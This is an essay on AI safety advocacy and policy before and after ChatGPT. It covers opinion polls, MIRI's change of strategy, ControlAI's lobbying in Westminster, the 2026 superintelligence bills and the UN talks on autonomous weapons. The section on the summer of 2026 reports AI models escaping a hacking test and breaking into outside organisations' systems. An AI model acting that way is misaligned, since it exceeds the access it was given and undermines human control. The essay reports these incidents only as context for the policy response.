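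Each legislator received one of six messages at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI that December. For comparison, one message gave only basic information about the organisation and a link to its website. Others told a story about AI or offered neutral facts with a fact sheet. Some messages dealt with economic and geopolitical effects, and others with social and ethical ones. The researchers counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

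Stories raised engagement by 30 per cent over the basic message, and expert information raised it by about as much. Legislators in both parties responded to social and ethical subjects as readily as to economic ones. Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more, which is unsurprising because some states' legislators meet for only a month a year. Legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law were also more likely to respond.

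The result shows that at least some legislators were open to hearing about AI a year before ChatGPT, and that the content of a message could affect how many responded. Reaching them was also cheap enough that a community able to fund research institutes could have afforded a mailing list. The response from states without AI laws suggests that legislators new to the subject were not especially hard to interest.

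The 30 per cent figure is a relative increase, so it doesn't show how many legislators engaged. Engagement could have risen from 2 legislators in 100 to between 2 and 3, or from 20 in 100 to 26. Clicking on a link is also far easier than voting for a bill that companies oppose. Without a matching experiment from after ChatGPT's release, nobody can say how much less receptive these legislators were in 2021.

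The experiment is also better evidence that early advocates could have interested legislators in AI than that they could have interested them in extinction. Its stories covered topics such as competition with China and the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. A legislator can easily understand what happened to Williams and imagine it happening to a voter. People worried about superintelligence had no such case in 2021 and had to rely on thought experiments.

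### A closed door or an untested one

Defenders of restraint can argue from this record that officials would not have listened to earlier warnings. Officials relied on AI researchers, and the researchers' own societies told them that superintelligence was a distant and perhaps imaginary problem. Even if an advocate had persuaded a senator in 2016, the senator's scientific advisers might have disputed the warning. On this view, the community was right to try to persuade researchers first. Even that took years, if Krueger was right in telling Transformer that most academics had dismissed the field until quite recently.

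Expert agreement helps a campaign but is not always necessary. European campaigners against genetically modified crops won tight restrictions without convincing most scientists that the food was dangerous. They had broad public support, which the AI safety community did not try to build. The crops were also new, so governments could restrict them without taking away something people already depended on, and much the same was true of advanced AI in 2016.

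Critics can argue that officials seemed unreceptive because so few people asked them to act. In 2016 the White House held a workshop on safety, recommended long-term research and discussed using expert surveys and forecasting tournaments to track progress. It declined to base policy on a worry about AI, but MIRI and its allies had not asked for a law. The White House's response is therefore poor evidence of how officials would have received a modest request, such as a small permanent office to monitor progress towards general AI. Officials who were already interested in monitoring might well have agreed.

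If more people had explained the danger, they might also have cleared up a common misunderstanding. Ng talked about software turning evil and doubted that computers were on the way to becoming conscious. Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI, told NPR that the desire to dominate came from testosterone, which AI systems would not have. The Chamber of Commerce also thought the fear was about sentient machines. Soares had explained to the White House that the worry was nearly the opposite, that a machine might be all too good at pursuing the goals its makers gave it, and that those goals might not be what the makers intended. Hardly anyone was making that point to a wide audience, and celebrities added to the confusion by talking about demons.

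The objection about timing would have remained even if the misunderstanding had been cleared up. Obama, Walsh, Ford and the White House report all relied on the belief that human-level AI was decades away, and someone who believed that could fully understand the danger and still put off acting on it. Advocates could answer in 2016 that laws, agencies and treaties also take decades to build, but none of the extracts that MIRI published used that argument to ask for any of them.

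## What the reaction after ChatGPT shows about the years before it

The public and officials were much more receptive to warnings about AI in 2023 than in 2016. Critics of restraint infer that both might have listened earlier if more people had explained the danger to them.

The inference works only if people in 2023 were responding mainly to the argument. But they heard the argument when they could also try chatbots for themselves and when famous scientists such as Hinton and Bengio were giving warnings. An advocate in 2017 could have offered only the argument. No one could have recruited the two scientists sooner, since both said that recent progress had changed their minds. Polls that asked the same question before and after ChatGPT help because they show what people thought before the chatbots and the warnings.

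### Worry before the chatbot

Monmouth University (2023) polled 805 American adults by telephone in the last week of January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release and well before that spring's open letters. It repeated several questions from its spring 2015 poll of 1,005 adults.

| Share of American adults who | 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| had heard "a lot" about recent developments in AI | 12% | 35% |
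| thought AI would do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| thought machines that think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |
| thought such machines would hurt people's quality of life | 54% | 56% |
| were very or somewhat worried that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race" | 44% | 55% |

Americans had heard far more about AI by 2023, but most of their opinions had hardly changed. Another firm had already asked in 1987 whether AI would do more harm than good, and 39 per cent expected more harm. Pessimism about AI was therefore common long before ChatGPT, and before the AI safety community existed.

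Worry about human existence rose by more than sampling error would normally explain. The order of the questions may account for part of the increase. In 2023, interviewers asked about human existence after new questions about ChatGPT, student cheating and a possible federal regulator, and those questions could have made people more anxious. The questions about harm, jobs and quality of life came before the new ones, and the answers to them barely changed. In both years, people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing, so news coverage doesn't explain the worry very well.

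The 2015 figure supports the critics most strongly. More than four in ten adults were already worried that AI might threaten humanity, although hardly anyone had campaigned about it. The worry was more common among people with no education beyond high school (54 per cent) than among college graduates (28 per cent). The community mostly talked to graduates and may have assumed that everyone shared their doubts. Grace had similarly guessed that the sceptics who could not be persuaded were mostly intellectuals.

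A second series gives a better idea of when opinion changed. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) includes six readings of a question about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited, more concerned, or equally both. In November 2021, when the wording was slightly different, 37 per cent were more concerned than excited. The figure was 38 per cent in mid-December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 52 per cent by early August 2023.

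ChatGPT's first two weeks therefore had no visible effect on concern. The increase came over the next eight months, when many more people tried chatbots, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the open letters and scientists' warnings appeared. Pew's figures can't show how much each contributed. Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023) also found Americans much warier of AI than in 2021, although they reported knowing no more about it.

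### Agreement without priority

A person can tell a pollster that AI is dangerous and never think about it again. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured both agreement and something close to salience. They surveyed 2,000 American adults online in June 2018. Of these, 82 per cent agreed that AI, robots or both were technologies that "require careful management", and 6 per cent disagreed.

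In *Preliminary Survey Results*, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues asked 4,000 Americans in January and February 2023 whether AI needs careful management. Agreement was 91 per cent, up from 83 per cent in 2018 by their calculation. They admit that the wording invites agreement, since few people would want a new technology managed carelessly. The share who "totally" agreed is more informative, and it rose from 52 to 71 per cent. The survey ended before the pause letter came out, so the campaigns of that spring cannot explain the change.

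Zhang and Dafoe also asked each respondent to rate five of 15 possible global risks, such as extreme weather, cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction, on how likely they were within ten years and how much damage they would do. Respondents rated harm from AI, along with harm from synthetic biology, among the less likely and less damaging risks. Yet the median respondent saw a 54 per cent chance that machines would be better than the typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks by 2028, and twelve per cent thought such machines would be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that people might have expected the danger to be more than ten years away. Whatever the reason, a politician in 2018 had little reason to think voters cared much about harm from AI.

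The two researchers knew that some experts took the danger far more seriously than the public did, and called this gap "a fruitful area for efforts to educate the public". Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, had helped pay for the survey. So from January 2019, the community had its own evidence that many people shared its concerns.

The same survey included a small test of such education, with discouraging results. Some respondents read a short news article about an AI arms race between the United States and China before answering questions about policy. An article that quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people had no measurable effect on their answers. One that quoted Musk on the risk of war slightly reduced support for more military spending on AI. The questions were about China and the military rather than safety rules, and a single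 article can't be expected to have much effect. But the result is more consistent with Segerie's view that persuasion takes repetition than with Alfour's view that it is easy.

Overall concern about AI has not risen since the summer of 2023. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults from late June 2026, in which 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Adults under 30 had grown more worried, and for the first time a majority of them, 55 per cent, were more concerned than excited. Jobs appear to be a large part of the worry. 71 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024.

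Pew did not ask people to rank AI against prices or health care, so the figures do not show how many would change their vote over AI. Leicht had found that voters who support safety rules seldom make them a priority. A reader of the LessWrong post *The public supports regulating AI for safety* argued that polls show the most support a policy can expect, because support weakens once opponents argue against it.

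### What local officials thought

Officials matter more than the general public to whether early lobbying would have worked. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022, and asked 504 officials the same questions a year later (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025).

Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent between the two surveys. Among Democrats it rose from 75 to 84 per cent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 per cent. The share who expected AI's overall effect through 2100 to be bad rose from 35 to 55 per cent. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences during that year, though many analysts credit ChatGPT with the wider surge in regulation.

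Most of these officials already wanted some regulation six months before ChatGPT, which weakens the claim that nobody in office would have listened. But the later increase in support was largest among Republicans, and a federal law would probably have needed votes from both parties. Local officials also don't regulate AI companies, and wanting "regulation" could mean wanting rules on surveillance or privacy. More than half said they did not know enough to make decisions about AI, so an expert could have been useful by briefing them, even without a bill to promote.

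### MIRI changes course

MIRI had largely given up on governments, so the reaction in 2023 surprised it. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained how the reaction had changed its strategy.

MIRI had changed direction before. Yudkowsky and his co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky decided he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such AI safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built up communities, including the rationalists, interested in clear thinking and threats to humanity's survival. In 2013 it moved to "agent foundations", theoretical research on how an intelligent agent should reason and make decisions, and tried to help other alignment researchers make a good start.

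Four years later, MIRI began a more engineering-heavy research programme. By December 2020 Soares thought the programme had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. It also continued some smaller research projects and debated with others in the field.

Throughout this time, MIRI mostly reached out to people who might do technical work. It thought governments would find an international halt to AI development extremely hard to agree on and enforce, so it put more hope in a technical solution. It had made little progress towards one, however, and by 2023 it had lost more of that hope, while its efforts to explain the danger had gone better than expected.

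Bourgon gave three reasons for the new emphasis on outreach. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected, and made them think that world-destroying AI might need few further advances. The public and policymakers were also more receptive to arguments about extinction than MIRI had expected at the start of the year. Yudkowsky's TIME article, for example, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Finally, the statements by Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the AI companies had made extinction a more acceptable subject, even among AI researchers. Bourgon attended a Senate forum at which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

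MIRI's main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Communication would support that aim, and both would probably take priority over research. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose one later. It still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but considered every other plan even less likely to succeed.

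One member of staff disagreed with the new order of priorities, and MIRI published the objection with the announcement. The dissenter accepted a short-term push on policy but thought that MIRI's strength was research, and that it could help develop the good safety standards governments needed and ways to measure whether a system met them. The dissenter also expected more from persuading scientific advisers and decision-makers at the AI companies, preferably with experiments, than from taking philosophical arguments to the public, and thought major regulation was unlikely within three years anyway. A reader of the announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research.

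Bourgon's account contains evidence for both sides. No campaign could have made GPT-4 or Hinton's change of mind happen sooner. But MIRI was also surprised that non-specialists reacted sensibly when they first heard the argument, and it could have tested their reaction years earlier at little expense.

MIRI has since tried to reach a much larger audience. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. A LessWrong commenter wrote some months later that many important people seemed to have read it, but that things would look very different if it had persuaded many of them.

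### Pessimists look back

The pessimistic commenter who conceded in 2023 that they had expected too little from governments had believed an argument, which they associated with Yudkowsky, that people would go on treating progress in AI as business as usual. They changed their mind after new developments alarmed a good number of people, which they said "really changed the landscape". They resolved to give less weight to Yudkowsky's claims about how the world works unless he backed them with a clear model.

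The commenter also described how people in the community adopted beliefs from each other. They had spent years recruiting for a secret research programme without knowing basic facts about it, because they relied on the judgement of a colleague, who had relied on Yudkowsky's. If others formed their views of government in the same way, the wide agreement that politicians would not listen may have rested on the opinions of a few people. But the commenter admitted only to misjudging how people would react to future events, which doesn't show that officials would have reacted the same way in 2018, before those events.

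*Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of essays posted that spring, reassesses what came next. Its author had helped write the original proposal for responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to hold back its models if tests reveal dangers it can't yet handle. The author recalls that the plan in mid-2024 was to use such promises to gain time and then get AI systems to help with safety research. The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development in the near future, even though the public had responded well to the warnings of 2023.

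By 2026 much of this had gone badly. According to *Have we already lost?*, most companies had adopted weaker policies than Anthropic's, and Anthropic had then loosened its own. AI was improving quickly, and the most ambitious safety research had not paid off. Most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, worked at Anthropic, so the community no longer had much independence. The American administration elected in November 2024 openly opposed "AI safety" and had reversed many of the policies the author had welcomed. One reader replied that this had been the plan of one circle, centred on the Constellation research office in Berkeley, not the whole field. The author still thought the community had not lost, partly because the American public is sceptical of AI.

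The series complicates the critics' argument about the years before 2023. The community remained interested in voluntary promises after it stopped generally avoiding politics, so its habit of relying on companies cannot have come only from a belief that the public would not listen.

### A test in Westminster

ControlAI has since tested how British politicians respond to blunt advocacy. It began with short campaigns around the Bletchley summit, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes, but found it hard to tell what they had achieved. Experts then warned its staff that superintelligence, extinction and binding regulation were too far outside the Overton window to raise with politicians. The staff ignored this advice, sent lawmakers cold emails and stated their fears bluntly to those who agreed to meet. By February 2026, they had briefed more than 150 lawmakers and won the support of 112. In January 2026,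 the House of Lords held one debate on the risk of extinction from AI and another on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

Alfour offered this record as proof that the experts were wrong. A reader who checked the list found that only 35 of the 112 sat in the 650-member House of Commons. The rest were in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The reader then searched for what five randomly chosen MPs from the list had said about AI. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the others, the reader found either nothing or comments on topics like deepfakes and data centres' effect on the climate. The reader doubted that any MP ranked an AI takeover among their five main issues, and added that the Lords debates several subjects every working day.

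Alfour replied that he had not written a full report on the campaign's effects. He was pointing out that experts had told him politicians could not hear about extinction, yet more than 150 politicians had. Segerie, who does similar work in France, called the result impressive. Another commenter distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. The commenter thought attention and information might be enough to get a signature, but a law would also take persuasion. Alfour said he wanted to lead lawmakers through a series of public steps, each harder and more important than the last.

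Signing a statement takes little effort, but the campaign does show that many politicians will discuss extinction without embarrassment. It is weaker evidence about the ten years that Alfour thinks the community lost. He says that the evidence he shows lawmakers most often is the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction. Lake's speech relied heavily on experiments in which the evaluation group Apollo had observed worrying behaviour in AI systems. A campaigner in 2017 had no such statement or experiments to cite.

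Seven months later, ControlAI got some lawmakers to back a specific bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. The bill, which ControlAI drafted, would prohibit the development and use of superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), it would define superintelligence by the damage it could do to national security if it overrode or evaded human authorities, and would let the government monitor and restrict technology that might lead to it. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Endorsing a bill that the government opposes takes more commitment than signing a general statement, though much less than passing a law.

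### The summer of 2026

Sobel introduced his bill after a summer of alarming news. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had got into the systems of three organisations. In September Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned and said that the people building superintelligence believed it might kill everyone by the end of the decade.

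Politicians in both countries proposed new laws that summer. In July, Democrats and Republicans sponsored an American bill requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tried to add an emergency shutdown power to a British cyber security bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced an American bill to ban superintelligence around the time Sobel introduced his. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the two proposed bans to growing fear that powerful systems would escape human control.

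The incidents clearly explain some of this. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report, says the attack on Hugging Face did a great deal to make lawmakers aware of the risk. Even Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI and has every reason to credit its campaign, gave much of the credit to events. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti said Coxon's warning made lawmakers around the world "wake up".

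But ControlAI had begun its work before the incidents. The Lords had debated a moratorium in January, and ControlAI already had 112 supporters in February. Miotti says it had also spent months sharing a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties, and according to Mynet it advised on the Sanders bill. The incidents probably prompted politicians to act when they did, but ControlAI's work helps explain why some of them proposed a ban on superintelligence. Without that work, they might have asked only for safer testing.

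Segerie argues that an incident changes policy only if the audience is prepared for it. This is plausible because people can draw different lessons from the same event. An official who had never heard of the danger of losing control of AI might treat the Hugging Face attack as an ordinary security failure and attribute Anthropic's breaches to a mix-up with a contractor, which was partly the cause. An earlier briefing on the subject would make officials more likely to recognise what the campaigners had described. Bourgon had also hoped in 2024 that early policy work would prove useful if a major accident later alarmed politicians.

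Some politicians may have needed little preparation. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the Labour MP Darren Jones wrote an open letter urging the United Nations to step in, and argued that governments had to act whether or not the warnings were genuine. It is unclear whether a campaigner had spoken to him beforehand. Researchers rather than advocates did some of the preparation. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had published research on models that break the rules of their tasks.

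The incidents and the campaigning together had not persuaded the British government by the autumn. It rejected both the shutdown power and the ban. Parliament scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill for 13 November 2026, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law and this one had no government support. The Republican majority in Congress seemed unlikely to pass the American ban either.

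No similar accident happened before 2022, so advocates who began in 2017 might have waited years for an event that made people listen. ChatGPT came first, and in the five years before it they could have trained speakers, got to know civil servants and prepared a few proposals. In the spring of 2023, some officials would already have heard the argument and, if someone had worked out what a law should contain, would have had a draft to consider.

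## What the campaign against autonomous weapons achieved

In 2013, almost ten years before ChatGPT, a public coalition began asking governments to ban autonomous weapons, and it has continued ever since. Its record is the nearest thing to a test of what the AI safety community might have won by campaigning in the same years.

A lethal autonomous weapon can choose a target and attack it without a person approving the strike. Once someone switches it on, it uses sensors to look for anything that fits a description set in advance. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. A drone doesn't count if a person flies it remotely and decides when to fire. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, and hardly anyone objects to certain kinds, such as ships' automatic missile defences.

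### Thirteen years of talks

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any army used them. On 23 April 2013, it had a robot hand out leaflets in Parliament Square in London. A photograph of the robot appears with Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021).

Governments took up the subject quickly. By November 2026 they had been discussing it for 13 years, according to a campaign statement in *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from LB.ua. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The treaty has separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers,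 and the campaigners wanted one for autonomous weapons.

The Future of Life Institute helped bring AI researchers into the argument. Its open letter of July 2015 called for a ban, unlike its January letter on AI research. In 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about small, cheap drones that hunt and kill people.

In December 2021, the members of the convention failed to agree on a ban at their review conference. By then the campaigners may already have missed their chance to act before anyone used the weapons. Common Dreams cites a United Nations report on the Libyan civil war which suggested that an autonomous weapon might have killed people there in 2020.

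Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution, but not a binding one. Their demands grew stronger over time. In 2023, states asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* describes the following year's resolution, in which states said that nobody may use a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. In 2025 the Assembly urged members of the convention to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’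 to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 2026 resolution called for the negotiations themselves.

| Vote | For | Against | States that voted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, First Committee | 164 | 5 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024, General Assembly | 166 | 3 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025, General Assembly | 164 | 6 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
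| October 2026, First Committee | 163 | 5 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Every member state can vote on a disarmament resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, then again in the full Assembly. The totals can differ because some delegations miss one of the votes. In 2023, the final resolution received 152 votes in favour (Podar, 2024, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*).

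Support therefore stayed at about the same level while the resolutions became more demanding, which is an achievement. But the United States supported the 2023 resolution and opposed the one in 2025. The campaign probably didn't cause this change, because the US position also hardened on unrelated disarmament questions. In 2024, for example, the US abstained on a proposed zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East, and in 2025, after a change of president, it voted against the proposal.

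### A night in Geneva

The next review conference, in November 2026, was the campaigners' best chance so far. In September, nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Government experts had also settled what an agreement might contain, but not whether it should be binding. Many governments were willing to go further, and a year earlier 42 states had declared themselves ready to negotiate, according to the campaign's own account (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

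Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting formal negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Diplomats said that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the organisers to cancel some formal sessions. On the last night, delegates argued for hours over a few words and finished after four in the morning (InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026)).

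States settled on a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to draw up an international agreement and recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that states had merely agreed to keep talking while the weapons enabled atrocities.

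Tegmark was a little too harsh, since the experts now have instructions to write an agreement and not just discuss one. But a single government can still keep the agreement from becoming binding in 2028, as Russia and others did this time.

### Why there is no treaty

The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so each has a veto. Russia told the First Committee in 2023 that it opposed any legally binding agreement on these weapons and any moratorium on them. It could have blocked a treaty even if the campaigners had persuaded every other member.

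The consensus rule doesn't explain why some governments object. Russia argued that autonomous weapons could perform better than human operators and make fewer mistakes, and that existing law already covered them. The United States, another leading developer, also wants freedom to build them. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that a government loses fewer soldiers when it sends machines to fight, so starting a war does it less political damage. In slides about this work, Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote that the weapons countries have banned tend to be inhumane and not very effective. They thought autonomous weapons were "too useful to get ban buy-in", and recommended limits on their use and autonomy.

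Defining the weapons was hard and also took years. Iran abstained in 2023 partly because it found the definition unclear. A rule might require a person to approve every strike, for example, but an officer who presses "confirm" each time the software suggests a target has very little control over the strikes. The definition was probably not the main obstacle to binding rules, though, because Russia and the United States still opposed them two months after the experts had agreed on a definition.

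Wartime use has made the weapons harder to give up. Armies have used weapons with some autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, though it is often unclear how much a person was involved in a particular attack. Activists say that drones that can strike on their own have appeared in a few places but are not yet widespread. But the fighting in Ukraine can't explain the failure of 2021, because Russia's full-scale invasion began two months later. Being at war also doesn't always turn a government against rules, since LB.ua lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one.

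Campaigners against landmines got round the veto in the 1990s. The governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines signed their own treaty in 1997, outside the United Nations and without Russia, China or the United States. Some observers and former military officers now suggest a similar route for autonomous weapons, according to InfoCom. But the landmine campaigners had two advantages. Mines had been maiming civilians for decades, so the public could see the victims, and many armies could manage without them. In 2013 the campaign against killer robots was warning about weapons that barely existed, and people worried about superintelligence had the same problem.

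Even the landmine ban has limits. Egypt, where millions of mines from the Second World War remain buried, complains that the treaty does not account for the needs of countries with long borders or require countries to remove mines they laid abroad. By December 2025, several members reportedly intended to leave the treaty.

### The case for joining in

Apart from the Future of Life Institute, the AI safety community mostly stayed out of the campaign. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, an analysis of the film's premise, reports that some people considered the film a distraction from the real danger, AI that improves itself without limit. The paper concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to threaten humanity's survival. For the weapons to become a global catastrophic risk, AGI would have to arrive late compared with simpler AI and manufacturing, drones would have to cost less than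 a dollar each, defences would have to fall behind, and armies would have to build swarms meant for killing civilians.

Anthony Aguirre, who worked with Tegmark at the Future of Life Institute, tried to change the community's mind. In Aguirre (2020), *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, he wrote that he had a "strong impression" that parts of effective altruism doubted the issue's importance. He argued mainly that the campaign offered practice for controlling AGI, which would require rival governments to cooperate on a technology in which each feared falling behind. They were unlikely to learn to do this all at once, and autonomous weapons raised many of the same difficulties, including secrecy, unpredictable machines and a race between states.

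Aguirre also thought that an agreement on autonomous weapons would be the easiest AI agreement to reach, because the public disliked the weapons, most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them, and no strong interest group was lobbying for them yet. If governments could agree on which decisions they would never leave to a machine, they would have a precedent for later rules on more powerful AI.

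He believed the weapons could be catastrophic in themselves, too. Suppose an armed drone costs $100, half the drones kill someone, and delivery doubles the cost. Each death then costs $400, and 100,000 deaths cost $40 million, far less than it takes to develop a nuclear weapon. Aguirre also feared that governments would start or escalate wars more readily. If machines save N soldiers' lives but raise the probability of a nuclear war that would kill M people from p to q, they cost more lives than they save when:

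(q − p) × M > N

If autonomous weapons save 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, raising the chance of such a war by only 0.005 percentage points would cancel the benefit. The calculation does not estimate the actual risk of escalation. One sceptical reader of the essay expected incidents to escalate less often if fewer people died in them.

Others doubted the value of practising on weapons. One reader wanted a workable proposal before anyone campaigned, and feared a pointless treaty would use up goodwill that governments and companies would need for regulating AGI. Aguirre answered that one international agreement usually makes the next easier. Another reader thought most new regulation does more harm than good, and that dramatic videos would lose the institute the trust it needed on more important questions. Aguirre replied that armies would adopt some policy on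 autonomous weapons anyway, and that informed outsiders were more likely to improve it than worsen it.

Events have given each of them some support. The institute doesn't seem to have lost much standing, since well-known researchers still signed its pause letter in 2023. But the campaign has not yet produced the precedent that Aguirre hoped for. The sceptic who had doubted his figures on escalation made the most accurate forecast. The sceptic accepted that an agreement looked fairly easy in 2020 but predicted that it would become harder as the weapons became more useful in battle.

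A few dozen more advocates from the AI safety community could hardly have removed Russia's veto, but they might have pushed sooner for a treaty outside the convention. They would certainly have learned something about diplomacy. By the time MIRI made an international halt its main aim, after ChatGPT's release, people who had spent ten years in Geneva would have known which officials handled such matters and how one delegation could hold up the rest.

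### What the two sides can claim

Critics of restraint can point out that a small coalition with an unusual worry got governments to discuss it almost immediately and kept them discussing it through several changes of leadership. The UN Secretary-General, the Pope and the Red Cross all came to support binding rules. The subject never gained the reputation for crankiness that defenders of restraint feared. Even Toby Walsh, who in 2017 called Musk alarmist for warning about superintelligence, wanted governments to regulate autonomous weapons at once.

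The campaign also revised its demand as it learned more. It now wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. Early advocates of AI safety rules might have adjusted their demands in the same way, which weakens the argument that a movement can't easily change an early demand. But it would have been harder to reverse a demand, or to change a rule once governments had adopted it.

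Defenders of restraint can reply that the campaign has produced no binding international rule. Yet its demand that machines not decide whom to kill was easy to understand, and companies put up little organised opposition, at least in the early years. A campaign about superintelligence in 2016 would probably have done worse, because its concern was harder to explain. Soares, for example, had to tell the White House that MIRI wasn't worried about software becoming evil.

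The defenders' argument is strong for treaties but much weaker for national laws. A bill on AI companies needs a majority in one legislature and doesn't need Russia's consent. The weapons campaign also asked governments to give up something they wanted for their own armies, while a safety law would have placed most of the burden on private firms. Officials often protect such firms, particularly when they fear losing a race with China, but they also regulate banks, airlines and drug companies. So the failure in Geneva is fairly weak evidence of whether Congress would have accepted a modest reporting rule in 2018.

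The campaign also offers little evidence of how AI companies would have responded. The critics think an early campaign could have won something before the industry organised against it. In Geneva the main opponents were governments, which had reasons to object before companies had much at stake. The campaign does show that the absence of a hostile industry isn't enough to win, but a campaign for a domestic law might have benefited more from that absence.

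Dangerous uses of AI are hard to restrict, in both weapons and civilian products, because harmless uses rely on much the same technology. A reader of Aguirre's essay noted that universities, farm suppliers and delivery companies were developing much the same navigation software as the armed forces. Governments would struggle to keep it out of weapons without restricting ordinary drones. The models behind chatbots have even more uses, so a legislator in 2018 might have struggled to restrict the dangerous uses without obstructing much harmless work.

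The campaign against autonomous weapons is most comparable to the effort to halt the development of superintelligence internationally. A halt would require the countries with the most advanced AI to accept limits on something that might give them a military advantage, and they have refused to do so even for autonomous weapons, which are much simpler. A separate treaty among willing countries would also achieve less than it did for landmines. Each country that gives up mines makes its own land safer, even if its neighbours keep theirs. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, one country outside the treaty that built it could endanger everyone.

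## How fairness advocates and the EU shaped the first AI rules

Before ChatGPT, both campaigners against autonomous weapons and AI ethics advocates pressed governments to restrict AI. The ethics advocates wanted limits on systems that police forces and employers already used. In 2021 the European Union began negotiating a general law on AI, and within months a few AI safety groups were lobbying over it. Their experience is the best evidence of how legislators and other campaigners might have responded if more safety groups had lobbied.

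### Faces from six parliaments

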